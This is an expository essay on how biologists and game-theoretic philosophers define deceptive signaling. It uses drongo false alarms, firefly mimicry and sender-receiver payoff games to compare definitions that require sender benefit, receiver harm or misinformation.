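# Sender benefit and receiver harm in formal definitions of deceptive signaling

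## How a signal can deceive without intention

Deceptive signaling is communication that misleads a receiver, and not by accident. People do it when they lie or bluff, and some fireflies do it by copying the mating flashes of the species they eat. Philosophers have traditionally defined deception by the deceiver's intent, which covers lying and bluffing but excludes the fireflies. Biologists, and later philosophers who work with game theory, have tried to define it instead by how the signal changes the receiver's information and who gains or loses when the receiver acts. Much of their disagreement is about the gains and losses.

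The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, spends over a quarter of its time following other animals, such as meerkats and pied babblers, while they look for food. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call and the other animals run for cover. But when one of them has found something large to eat, the drongo may give an alarm call with no predator nearby. The animal runs, and the drongo takes the food it leaves behind. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), for *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, watched 64 individually ringed drongos make 688 attempts at theft in the Kalahari Desert. They estimated that stolen food makes up 23 percent of what the birds eat.

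Drongos use 51 types of call in their false alarms, and 45 of those mimic the alarms of other species. In one experiment, Flower and colleagues played three alarms in a row to babblers that had food. The babblers reacted less to the third alarm when all three were the same type, but as strongly as before when the third was a new type. After a failed theft, wild drongos were more likely to change the call in their next attempt on the same species, and the change made success more likely.

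A drongo that had merely learned to switch calls whenever the last one brought no food would show much the same behavior, without thinking about what meerkats think. Some researchers do treat such flexible use of true and false signals as evidence of something like theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Flower and colleagues are more cautious, noting that similar behavior in different species may come from different mechanisms. Flower told National Geographic that simple mechanisms can produce apparently complex behavior.

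On the traditional definition, one person deceives another exactly when she intentionally gives him a false belief. We can't use this definition to tell whether a drongo deceives a meerkat, because nobody knows whether the drongo intends anything about the meerkat's beliefs, or whether a fleeing meerkat has a belief that could be false. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis point out that the definition is too narrow even for people. A poker player who makes a big bet can deceive her opponent without convincing him that she has a strong hand, as long as she creates enough doubt to make him fold.

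### The sender-receiver game

Defining deception without beliefs or intentions requires some other way to describe what a signal does. The usual one is the sender-receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later extended to animals and simpler organisms. In *Signals* (2008 draft, published in 2010), Skyrms describes the game as follows. Chance determines which of several states the world is in. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. A sender's strategy is a rule for which signal to send in each state, and a receiver's strategy is a rule for which act to take on each signal. Either rule may be probabilistic.

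The signals start out with no meaning. Lewis's simplest game has two states, two signals and two acts, and both players win if the act fits the state and get nothing otherwise. The sender can use the first signal for the first state and the second for the second, or the other way round. Both conventions work equally well, provided the receiver's rule matches. The players don't have to agree on a convention in advance. Skyrms models a population in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, and shows that almost every starting mixture ends up at one convention or the other. The payoff can be offspring or anything else that makes a behavior more frequent, so the same model covers monkeys and bacteria.

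A game almost as small can model the interaction between the drongo and the meerkat. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, and each cell lists the drongo's first and the meerkat's second.

| | Meerkat flees | Meerkat stays |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |
| No hawk | 5, 6 | 0, 10 |

The drongo gets a payoff of 5 whenever the meerkat runs and drops its food. The meerkat gets 10 for running when there is a hawk or staying when there isn't, 6 for running when there is no hawk, and 0 for staying when there is one.

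Suppose a hawk is nearby one time in five. The prior probabilities, those that hold before any signal, are 1/5 for hawk and 4/5 for no hawk. With only these to go on, a meerkat averages 8 if it stays (4/5 of 10) and 6.8 if it flees, so staying is better.

Now suppose the drongo calls whenever there is a hawk and also a quarter of the time when there is none. It calls with a hawk present 1/5 of the time and without one 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5 of the time. Half of its calls are therefore true, so a call raises the probability of a hawk from 1/5 to 1/2. Fleeing then has an expected payoff of 8 and staying only 5, so fleeing is the meerkat's *best response* to the call, meaning the act with the highest expected payoff given the probabilities after the signal. If the drongo is silent, there is certainly no hawk, and the meerkat's best response is to go on eating.

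The meerkat in this example responds as well as any receiver could to a drongo whose hawk alarms are false half the time, but it still loses its food when the alarm is false. Fallis and Lewis also give the receiver in their examples a best response, so that the deception never depends on the receiver being ill-informed or irrational.

A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. This pair is not an equilibrium, because as long as the meerkat flees at every call, the drongo would do better by calling falsely more often. But once the drongo calls on more than five in eight of the occasions when there is no hawk, the probability of a hawk given a call drops below 2/7, and the meerkat's best response is to ignore the calls. In the field, too, receivers come to disregard a deceptive signal that is too common relative to the honest one.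 Drongos seem to be able to deceive more often by varying their calls.

How much information signals can carry in such a game depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests agree. The two have *common interest* when they rank the acts in each state in the same way, as they do throughout Lewis's game. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith 2012) describes the opposite extreme, where the rankings are reversed in every state and no informative signaling can last, because either the receiver would use the signal against the sender or the sender would exploit the receiver's trust in it. The drongo's case lies in between. When a hawk is overhead, both animals do better if the meerkat flees, but when there is no hawk, only the drongo does. Because their interests agree when there is a hawk, the meerkat has a reason to heed the drongo's calls, which lets the drongo gain from a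 false call when there is none.

### Skyrms's definition

The 2010 edition of *Signals* contains the definition that most of the later debate starts from. It has four parts.

The first concept is *misinformation*. A signal carries information if it changes the probabilities of the states, and it carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. The drongo's false alarm does both, since it lowers the probability of the true state, no hawk, from 4/5 to 1/2 and raises that of the false state, a hawk, from 1/5 to 1/2. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, explains these as objective probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. They measure how often a hawk is present given what the meerkat has heard, not what the meerkat believes, so an animal with no opinions can still receive misinformation.

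The sender must also send the misinformation *systematically*. A drongo's false alarms over food meet this condition because they recur. An alarm given once because the drongo mistook a pigeon for a hawk misinforms the meerkat just as much, but it is an isolated error.

The remaining two conditions concern payoffs, and Skyrms combines them in a single phrase, saying that the misinformation "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver." The first half is the *sender-benefit clause*, which the drongo satisfies because it gets 5 for the false call and would have got 0 for staying silent. The second half is the *harm clause*, which the meerkat also seems to satisfy, because it gets 6 and would have got 10 if it had known the sky was empty.

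The definition doesn't mention a mind. To exclude honest mistakes, it requires that the sender benefit, instead of requiring intention as the traditional definition does. The idea is that whatever benefits the sender tends to happen again. Other published definitions keep, drop or revise one or both of the payoff clauses, but the first part of this definition has a fault that needs fixing before we consider them.

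### Misled, or only less than fully informed

Probabilities must add up to one, so when a signal rules out one false state, that state's probability shifts to the remaining states, normally including other false ones. Skyrms's definition counts this increase in the probability of false states as misinformation.

Fallis and Lewis use an example to show what is wrong with Skyrms's definition, under which a signal carries misinformation if it makes a false state more probable. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, you have received misinformation in Skyrms's sense, because your probability that it is under the first has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Yet you have only learned one place where the ball is not, and it is very hard to see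 how that could mislead anyone.

The same problem arises outside the cups example. Suppose the first of three states is true, and a piece of evidence moves their probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation because the second state is false and its probability has risen. Evidence that reverses the change is also misinformation, because it raises the probability of the third state, which is false too. A step from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is misinformation for the same reason. Yet the two forward steps together, which Fallis and Lewis describe as two wrongs making a right, raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the probabilities of both false states.

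Their remedy is to judge the distribution as a whole. A signal is *misleading* if and only if it moves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth, where the truth is the distribution that gives the actual state 1 and every other state 0. There are several ways to measure this distance. The logarithmic measure, which Godfrey-Smith describes, is −log₂ p, where p is the receiver's probability for the true state. For the cups it falls from about 1.58 to 1. The Brier measure adds up the squared errors over all the states, and it falls from 2/3 to 1/2. On both measures, the empty cup brings you closer to the truth. The drongo's false alarm raises the first measure from 0.32 to 1 and the second from 0.08 to 0.5, so it still misleads.

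With only two states, the repair makes no difference, because the probability of the false state can rise only if that of the true state falls. With three or more, the measures can disagree. If the probability of the true state falls from 0.40 to 0.38, and the remaining probability, which was all on one false state, is now split equally between two, accuracy falls by the logarithmic measure but rises by the Brier measure. Fallis and Lewis do not choose between the two, and argue that all the measures in the literature agree in most cases. For instance, a shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0) when the second state is true reduces accuracy on all of them, because raising the probability of the first state to 7/9 outweighs the gain from ruling out the third.

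The repair changes what counts as deception. Skyrms gave an example in which every signal is deceptive by his definition, yet the arrangement is stable. He took it to refute Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. The probabilities in that example move as they do with the cups. Godfrey-Smith objects that the sender merely says less than she knows: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." On the accuracy-based notion, nobody in the example is misled, so it cannot be a case of deception, let alone universal deception.

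This definition has a drawback, however, which Zack Davis's *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* illustrates by putting numbers on the firefly case. An approaching male faces a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and an empty patch of forest with probability 1/2. When the first predator copies the mating flash, the male's probability for a predator falls to 0 as he flies toward one, which is misleading on any account. But suppose that generations later all predators copy the flash, and the male's probabilities have adjusted. After a flash, he now assigns probability 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. When the flash comes from a predator, his probability for the true state has doubled, so he is better informed than he was before the flash, even if he is then eaten. Fallis and Lewis accept that the mimicry is then sneaky but no longer deceptive, a result many readers will find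 hard to accept. The drongo's alarm avoids this difficulty, at least in the two-state game, where the meerkat's probabilities already allow for the false calls and each false call still moves them away from the truth.

Skyrms's wording does not specify a baseline for measuring the sender's gain and the receiver's loss, and the choice can change whether a signal counts as deceptive. A meerkat that runs from a drongo's false alarm gets 6, so it loses 4 compared with the 10 it would have got with full knowledge. But a meerkat that flees at every call averages 9.2 in this game, which is better than the 8 it would average by ignoring drongos altogether, because it gains more from the true alarms than it loses from the false ones. It is also not obvious that a definition of deception needs both payoff clauses. Skyrms thought it mattered little whether the harm clause stayed in, and Fallis and Lewis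 would keep the requirement that the sender benefit but drop the requirement that the receiver lose.

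## What the benefit and harm clauses are meant to do

Skyrms took his two payoff clauses from biology, writing that he "will not shrink from following the biological literature". Biologists had by then been defining deception by gains and losses for more than a decade. They agreed that the sender must gain but disagreed about whether the receiver must lose.

The definition in Marc Hauser's chapter *Minding the Behaviour of Deception* (1997) has both clauses, as Fallis and Lewis report. So does John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition (2003), which Birch quotes. They start from a signal that animals give in more than one circumstance and that always gets the same response. Receivers usually benefit from responding, but there can be deception if in some other circumstance "the same response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense." The drongo's true and false alarms fit this definition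 well.

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, do not require harm to the receiver. In their definition, a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler and responds in a way that "benefits the signaler" and "is appropriate if Y means X", although X is not the case. In the drongo example, Y is the call and X is the presence of a hawk, and the call can be deceptive even if the meerkat is no worse off for running.

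For deception, the philosophers Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, require a message with false content that gets the receiver to "behave in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver." McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, keeps Skyrms's benefit and harm clauses but restates them so that senders must systematically send the signal to their own benefit and the receiver's detriment. He also replaces misinformation with a condition called *misuse*. Two other definitions have neither clause. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, count a trait as deceptive if its function is to misinform, and Birch asks whether the sender's strategy exploits a response that the receiver has for other reasons.

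| Definition | Must the sender gain? | Must the receiver lose? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser | Yes | Yes | The sender misleads the receiver, or merely keeps him from learning something |
| Maynard Smith and Harper | Yes | Yes | The response is one that usually benefits receivers |
| Searcy and Nowicki | Yes | No | The response suits what the signal usually goes with, which is absent this time |
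| Skyrms | Yes | Yes, but he thinks it matters little | The sender systematically sends misinformation |
| McWhirter | Yes | Yes | The sender uses the signal differently from the average sender |
| Shea and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The message has false content |
| Fallis and Lewis | Yes | No | The signal makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate |
| Artiga and Paternotte | No | No | The trait has the function of misinforming |
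| Birch | No | No | The receiver responds as he does because the response pays in another situation |

Definitions vary partly because people want different things from the payoff clauses. They use them to exclude honest mistakes and signals that are merely vague. Some want to avoid saying what an animal's signal means. Some think that deception is a conflict of interest, so the definition should mention one.

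### Deception and error

Searcy and Nowicki's definition builds on one that Mitchell proposed in 1986, in which deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not the case. A drongo that gives a false alarm to steal food meets this description, but so does a bird that mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and gives the alarm, as Mitchell himself pointed out. Searcy and Nowicki therefore added the requirement that the signaler benefit from the response. They classify a false signal that doesn't benefit the signaler as an error.

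Mitchell was uneasy about this use of "benefit", which he thought was "taken from human affairs" and mostly reflected what a human observer believes is good for an animal. Searcy and Nowicki answer that the word has a straightforward meaning in evolutionary biology, where an action benefits an animal if it increases the representation of that animal's genes in later generations.

The benefit clause can exclude errors because a signal that benefits its sender tends to recur. Fallis and Lewis point out that a loss to the receiver doesn't explain why a sender would mislead it. A meerkat that flees because a drongo mistook a pigeon for a predator loses just as much as one that flees because a drongo gave a false alarm to steal its food, so the harm clause can't distinguish the two cases.

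The benefit clause can't always do so either, if it requires only that the sender gained on the occasion. Suppose the mistaken drongo notices that the meerkat has dropped its food, and eats it. The drongo has gained 5 from a false alarm and all of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions hold, but the call was still a lucky mistake. Gains from false alarms explain why drongos keep giving them over food, but this gain doesn't explain why this drongo called. Skyrms excludes one-off cases like this by requiring that the sender send the misinformation systematically. Fallis and Lewis go further and treat explaining why the signal is sent as the whole point of the benefit clause.

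### Useful but incomplete information

A sender may be vague because she has too few signals to give each state its own. Even a cooperative sender must then use one signal for several states. Birch calls this an *information bottleneck*.

Suppose some monkeys have a single alarm call for leopards and eagles. There is a leopard about a quarter of the time, an eagle a quarter of the time, and neither half the time. Climbing a tree is worth 10 against a leopard and 0 against an eagle, diving into a bush is the reverse, and crouching in a thicket is worth 7 against either. Feeding is worth 10 when there is no predator and 0 when there is one, and the other three actions are worth 0 when there is no predator. The sentinel and the listener always get the same payoff, so they have common interest.

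After an alarm, the listener has even chances of facing a leopard or an eagle, so its best response is the thicket, with a payoff of 7 against 5 for the tree or the bush. When a leopard comes and the sentinel calls, the call raises the probability of an eagle from 1/4 to 1/2. There is no eagle, so the call is misinformation in Skyrms's sense. The sentinel also does this systematically, but nobody would want to call it deception.

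Which payoff clause excludes the case depends on what we compare the payoffs with. Without an alarm, the listener would have kept feeding, and with a leopard there both monkeys would have got 0. They got 7, so both gained compared with silence, and the case fails the harm clause. But if the listener had known it was a leopard, it would have climbed a tree and both would have got 10. Both therefore lost compared with full knowledge, and the case fails the benefit clause instead. With common interest, the sender can never gain compared with full knowledge, because a fully informed receiver takes the act that is best for the sender too.

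Some accounts exclude the sentinel without considering payoffs. For Fallis and Lewis, the alarm isn't deceptive because it raised the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/2 and ruled out a false one, bringing the listener closer to the truth. Searcy and Nowicki ask whether the signaler has broken a convention. They use this test against Hauser, who counts silence as deception when an animal would typically call in that context and benefits from keeping quiet. Their counterexample is an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat. Others would like to hear about smaller finds too, but the call is still a reliable sign of abundant food.

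Skyrms has to rely on the payoff clauses here, and they give the wrong result once the two players' interests diverge a little. Suppose a sender could distinguish two states but uses one signal for both, because she likes the compromise the receiver then settles for. She gains and he loses compared with what each would get if he knew the state, so Skyrms's definition counts her as a deceiver, even though her signal only rules out some other state, as the empty cup does. According to Fallis and Lewis, Shea and colleagues call such a case strategic withholding and distinguish it from deception. Martínez raises a related objection in *Deception as cooperation*. He models sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, each with a separate measure of how bad its distortions are. He argues that some of the resulting arrangements are perfectly cooperative, yet count as manipulative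 and deceptive on Skyrms's theory.

### Doing without false content

Lies are usually false, but it is much less clear that a firefly's flash can be false, since it would have to mean something definite. Birch agrees with Skyrms that animal signals have false content only in special circumstances, and thinks biologists need a notion of deception that applies more widely. A definition that doesn't require falsehood needs some other way to distinguish deception, and biologists have usually chosen harm to the receiver.

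Birch thinks this is why Maynard Smith and Harper include a harm clause. Without it, their definition would cover any signal that animals give in more than one circumstance, as long as it helps the receiver in one and the sender in another. Mutually useful signals such as the monkeys' alarm would again count as deceptive. The harm clause excludes them without anyone having to decide whether the alarm means "leopard", "eagle" or "hide".

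Searcy and Nowicki can do without the clause because they are willing to talk about what a signal means. Birch objects that their condition is far too easy to meet. Fleeing would be appropriate if an alarm call meant that a 4x4 full of poachers was coming, so any alarm that benefits the caller would count as deceptive when there are no poachers. The objection holds against their numbered conditions taken literally. But Searcy and Nowicki also explain that we can find out what a signal means to the receiver by looking at what usually accompanies it and whether the response suits that. By this test, a meerkat alarm means a predator, because meerkats usually hear alarms when predators are nearby and only very rarely when trucks are.

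Searcy and Nowicki themselves raise a harder problem. If male frogs with deeper croaks are larger and females prefer deeper croaks, the females may be choosing large males, but they may also be choosing for something else, such as age. Searcy and Nowicki say researchers can only measure, as carefully as possible, which kind of information the females benefit from. So although their definition doesn't require the receiver to lose, it still needs the receiver's payoffs to work out what the signal is about.

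If this is what the harm clause is for, a definition that already requires false content should not need it, and Birch finds it puzzling that Shea and colleagues include both. The receiver's interests enter their account twice, since they also derive a signal's content from whether it leaves both parties better off than they would be without it. According to Birch, they assign a signal definite content only when the population is at an equilibrium. Their definition would then exclude the drongo that calls falsely a quarter of the time, because it and the meerkat are not at an equilibrium.

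### McWhirter's misuse

A meerkat may have some experience of drongos in general without knowing the habits of the one calling. McWhirter's definition relies on this kind of ignorance. The receiver responds to a signal based on how the average sender uses it, so a sender who uses it differently can exploit the receiver.

Suppose again that drongos on average call on a quarter of the occasions when there is no hawk, so that a call leaves an even chance of a hawk. One rogue calls on every such occasion. Its calls carry no information about hawks, so the probability of a hawk should stay at 1/5, but a meerkat that can't tell the rogue from the others will respond as if it were 1/2. Fallis and Lewis say that a sender misuses a signal in a given state if the true state is more probable given that the signal came from her than given that it came from the average sender, and some false state is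 less probable. (The second condition is redundant, because if the true state is more probable, some false state must be less probable.) Here the true state is "no hawk", with probability 4/5 given a call from the rogue and 1/2 given a call from the average drongo. Their human example is a rogue who says "I love you" for his own advantage in a population where most people say it only when it is true.

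According to Birch, McWhirter adds both payoff clauses because misuse by itself covers too much. A nervous drongo that mistakes every pigeon for a hawk also gives more false alarms than average, so it misuses the call. McWhirter agrees that a definition of deception must exclude mistakes, and the benefit clause is meant to do this. Misuse also includes departures from the average that help the receiver, such as when a sender gets around an information bottleneck and so conveys more than other senders do. McWhirter needs the harm clause to exclude these cases.

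Fallis and Lewis give an example of such a helpful rogue. Three states are equally likely, and the average sender's first signal moves the receiver's probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), as it would if most senders always sent it in the first and second states and half the time in the third. The rogue never sends it in the third state. When she sends it in the first state, the probability of that state given her strategy is 1/2, compared with 2/5 for the average sender, so this is misuse. But the receiver's probability for the true state rises from 1/3 to 2/5, and he is closer to the truth than before on every proposed measure. Fallis and Lewis conclude that it would be a stretch to call this deception even if the rogue benefited.

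McWhirter could reply that the receiver must also lose, and that this one seems to have been helped. But Fallis and Lewis say that Skyrms measures the loss against full knowledge, and the reply fails on that measure. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two signals. Half the senders use the first signal for the first state and the second for the second, and the other half do the reverse. A receiver who can't tell which kind of sender sent a signal learns nothing about the state from it. Suppose he therefore takes a safe act, which gives him 6 and the sender 12. If he knew the state, he would take an act that gives him 10 and the sender 4. (A wrong guess gives him 0, so guessing is worth only 5.) Every signal in this population is misuse, because anyone who knew which kind of sender had sent it would know the state for certain. Compared with full knowledge, every sender gains 8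 and every receiver loses 4. By McWhirter's conditions, every signal is therefore deceptive, although none changes anyone's probabilities.

This arrangement is also an equilibrium. In his dissertation under Skyrms, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter says that his definition allows universal deception in equilibrium, contrary to Kant. If that deception is of this sort, it is no better a counterexample to Kant than Skyrms's own, since nobody is misled in either.

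Requiring misuse also excludes cases that look like plain deception. If every drongo in the Kalahari calls falsely a quarter of the time, none departs from the average, so none misuses the alarm. Yet each false alarm still misleads the meerkat and makes it lose a meal. Artiga and Paternotte report that McWhirter defends the claim that no behavior can be deceptive in a uniform population. Fallis and Lewis think such cases show that misuse is not necessary for deception, and on this point they seem to be right.

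### Conflict of interest, weak and strong

In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked the idea that animals signal to share useful information. According to Searcy and Nowicki, they argued that a signaler tries to manipulate the receiver to its own advantage, and that any information it does share is likely to be false. On this view, it is natural to define deception as one animal gaining at another's expense. Artiga and Paternotte accept that deceivers generally gain and their victims generally lose, but deny that they must. Birch worries about how a definition that requires both would affect research. A biologist who looks for misinformation and then checks for a gain and a loss will pass over any animal that misinforms another to the other's benefit, however similar the behavior is otherwise.

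Skyrms himself wrote of the harm clause, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." He suggested calling it *weak deception* when misinformation systematically benefits the sender, and *strong deception* when the receiver also loses.

Birch thinks weak deception would be a very broad category that includes all the useful but ambiguous signals from which senders systematically benefit. Whether he is right again depends on what we measure gains against. If we measure them against what would happen if the receiver knew the true state, the sender can gain only when the receiver acts differently than he would with that knowledge. With that knowledge, he would choose the act that is best for him in that state. So whenever the sender gains, the receiver loses, unless two acts are equally good for him. The drongo gains only because the meerkat runs, and the meerkat loses by running. On this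 comparison, the benefit clause is enough to show a conflict of interest, weak and strong deception are almost the same, and Skyrms was right that the choice between them matters little.

If we compare with silence instead, the monkey that warns of a leopard gets 7 rather than 0, and so does the monkey it warns. Their interests do not conflict, but the sentinel would count as a weak deceiver because the same call is also used for eagles.

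## Comparing payoffs with those of a fully informed receiver

Skyrms's definition doesn't specify what to compare the sender's and receiver's payoffs with. According to Fallis and Lewis, both McWhirter and Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, inferred the comparison from how Skyrms treats his examples. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Skyrms calls a sender manipulative for getting the receiver to choose one act when "accurate knowledge of the state would lead her to choose" another. Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain.

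Artiga and Paternotte write this *full-knowledge baseline* as a pair of inequalities. In slightly different notation, let s be the true state, a the act that the receiver chooses after the signal, and a* the act that is best for the receiver in s. Then:

- the sender gains if Sender(a, s) > Sender(a*, s)
- the receiver loses if Receiver(a, s) < Receiver(a*, s)

Sender(a, s) and Receiver(a, s) are the sender's and receiver's payoffs when the receiver does a in state s. When a drongo gives a false alarm, s is "no hawk", a is fleeing and a* is staying. The drongo therefore gains 5 and the meerkat loses 4.

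Both inequalities use the receiver's best act. Whether the sender has gained therefore depends on what would have been best for somebody else.

### What follows from the formula

The receiver can never gain relative to this baseline, because a* by definition gives him the highest payoff available in state s. Receiver(a, s) can equal Receiver(a*, s) but can't exceed it, so "harm" here means only that he chose a suboptimal act.

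Doing worse than a fully informed receiver is a very weak sense of harm. Suppose a weather forecaster correctly tells you that there is an 80 percent chance of rain, and you carry an umbrella all day under a clear sky. With full information you would have left it at home, so you have lost in this sense, even though the forecast was as good as anyone could make it. A receiver can also lose in this sense when the signal has no effect on him. If a sender sends the same signal in every state, the receiver learns nothing from it and does what he would have done anyway, which will sometimes be wrong. Skyrms's definition doesn't count such a signal as deceptive, but only because the signal carries no misinformation.

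Averaging over many occasions doesn't help the receiver either, since he loses or breaks even on each of them. A meerkat that heeds drongos averages 9.2 and a fully informed one would average 10, so on this baseline it loses 0.8 by an arrangement that serves it well. A well-meant lie can't put the receiver ahead either. At best it gets him to do what he would have done if he had known the truth, and then he is level. (This assumes that payoffs depend only on the state and the act. Someone might be happier not knowing what his friends thought of his speech, whatever he did with the knowledge, but these games leave no room for that.)

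Compared with when the receiver has full knowledge, the sender gains only if the receiver chooses an act that the sender prefers to a*. This is impossible when the two players agree on which act is best, as they do under common interest, because a* is then also the sender's best act. It remains impossible however much they disagree about the other acts.

Ties in the receiver's payoffs are a minor complication. Suppose a diner would enjoy the fish and the lamb equally, and the waiter, who wants to get rid of the fish, falsely tells him that the lamb has run out. The diner loses nothing. Whether the waiter gains depends on which dish the diner would have ordered if he had known both were available, and the formula doesn't specify this.

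### Whether withholding detail is harm

Fallis and Lewis illustrate the baseline by recasting a game from Skyrms's book as a story about a simple animal species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. The female signals her type, and the male then chooses where to mate. The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
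| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. After the first signal, the male is equally likely to be facing a terrestrial or an amphibious female. He goes to the beach because it gives him 8 for certain, while dry land and water would each give him 5 on average. After the second signal, he goes to the water. This is an equilibrium, and the female gets her maximum of 10 whatever her type.

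An amphibious female gets 10 on the beach, and the male gets 8. If he had known her type, he would have taken her to the water, where she would have got 2 and he 10. Compared with full knowledge, she gains 8 and he loses 2. Her signal also raised the probability that she was terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. This is misinformation in Skyrms's sense, so by his definition she has deceived the male. The same holds for a terrestrial female, but not for an aquatic one, since the male then goes to the water just as he would with full knowledge.

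The amphibious female has only told the male, truthfully, that she is not aquatic. His probabilities change as yours do when you find the third cup empty. It seems odd to say that she harmed him by giving him useful but incomplete information.

Fallis argues that signals like hers only fail to make the receiver as well off epistemically as he could have been. But he also thinks Skyrms is right to call them deceptive in an important sense of "deception", which he takes from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. Fallis and Lewis explain that, in this sense, preventing someone from ending up better informed counts as deception. They side, however, with most philosophers, who would call this keeping someone in the dark.

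The full-knowledge baseline is more selective than Chisholm and Feehan's notion, because a missing detail counts as a loss only if the receiver would have acted on it. Martínez describes a second equilibrium of the same game that shows the difference. Terrestrial females send one signal, and amphibious and aquatic females send another. The male takes terrestrial females to dry land and the others to the water. He can't tell an amphibious female from an aquatic one, but he wouldn't act on the difference, since water is best for him with either. He gets 10 every time, as he would with full knowledge.

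Females average about 4.7 in this second arrangement, compared with 10 in the first, while males average 10 instead of about 8.7. Yet no female has lost anything relative to the full-knowledge baseline, because a fully informed male would treat her the same way. In this game, using that baseline means measuring gains and losses from the equilibrium that is best for the male.

Martínez objects to this asymmetry. He argues that the male could be said to manipulate the female by refusing to go to the beach, so either the receiver is manipulating the sender in the second equilibrium or nobody is manipulating anybody in either equilibrium. He grants that it would be awkward to say that the male *deceives* the female, and this distinction between manipulation and deception seems right to me, because the female already knows her type and the male isn't hiding anything from her. A definition of deception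 can reasonably treat the two players differently, but then a loss relative to its baseline doesn't show that anyone has been treated unfairly.

Martínez also constructs a compromise between the two equilibria. It uses three signals, to which the male responds by going to dry land, the water or the beach. Terrestrial females send the dry-land signal 30 percent of the time and the beach signal otherwise. Amphibious females send the water signal 70 percent of the time and the beach signal otherwise, and aquatic females always send the water signal. Females then average about 7.3 and males about 9.3, each exactly halfway between their payoffs in the two equilibria.

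When an amphibious female sends the beach signal, she still gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. The probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 0.7. The signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition, and Martínez notes that it is also misleading on the accuracy-based measures. He counts the water signal as deceptive too, but this looks like a slip, because water is the male's best choice with both types of female that send it. By the formula, neither the female nor the male gains or loses.

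Martínez finds it awkward to speak of manipulation when the arrangement as a whole is this fair. He acknowledges that no equilibrium of the game achieves this compromise, which would not last because an amphibious female does better by always sending the beach signal. Still, it shows that a particular signal can leave a receiver worse off than full knowledge would, even under an arrangement he has good reason to accept.

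The baseline also fails to distinguish the amphibious female in the first equilibrium from a predatory firefly. Once all the predators copy the mating flash, a male who sees it can rule out only an empty patch of forest, just as a male who sees the amphibious female's signal can rule out only that she is aquatic. In both cases, the sender does better and the receiver does worse than if the receiver were fully informed, although the firefly's victim loses far more. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes the two cases by asking which uses of a signal keep the practice going. Male fireflies respond to flashes because some come from mates, and the predators' flashes would undermine that response if they became more common. In the mating game, the signals of terrestrial and amphibious females help to maintain the male's response as much as any others do.

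In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis gave up their earlier view that the established mimicry isn't deceptive. They offered a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead its victim. They looked for the difference in the signal's content, and could not have found it in the full-knowledge payoffs.

### A lie that pays less than the truth would

The baseline can also be too demanding, as Fallis and Lewis show with another game about the same animals. The payoffs in their game fit a clinic just as well.

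Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a migraine, an infection or nothing wrong, and knows which. The clinic can give a painkiller, give an antibiotic or send the patient home. The patient reports their condition on a machine with only two buttons, "migraine" and "no migraine". In each pair of payoffs, the patient's comes first.

| | Painkiller | Antibiotic | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
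| Infection | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Nothing wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

At first every patient answers honestly. The clinic gives a painkiller to anyone who presses "migraine". Of those who press "no migraine", half have an infection and half have nothing wrong. The clinic sends them all home because its average payoff is 6 if it does and 5 if it gives them an antibiotic. The patients with infections get a payoff of 2.

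A patient with an infection would get 5 if he pressed "migraine", because the painkiller gives him some relief. Suppose some patients discover this, and two in seven of those with infections now press "migraine". A patient who presses it then has a migraine with probability 7/9 and an infection with probability 2/9, so the painkiller is still the clinic's best response. When a patient with an infection presses it, the clinic's beliefs become less accurate on every measure.

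Patients with infections get a payoff of 5 from lying and 2 from honesty, and their average payoff is about 2.9. Lying spreads because its payoff is above this average, so the deception is not accidental. Eventually all patients with infections press "migraine". The button then means "migraine or infection" and no longer misleads the clinic, so the deception happens while lying is still spreading.

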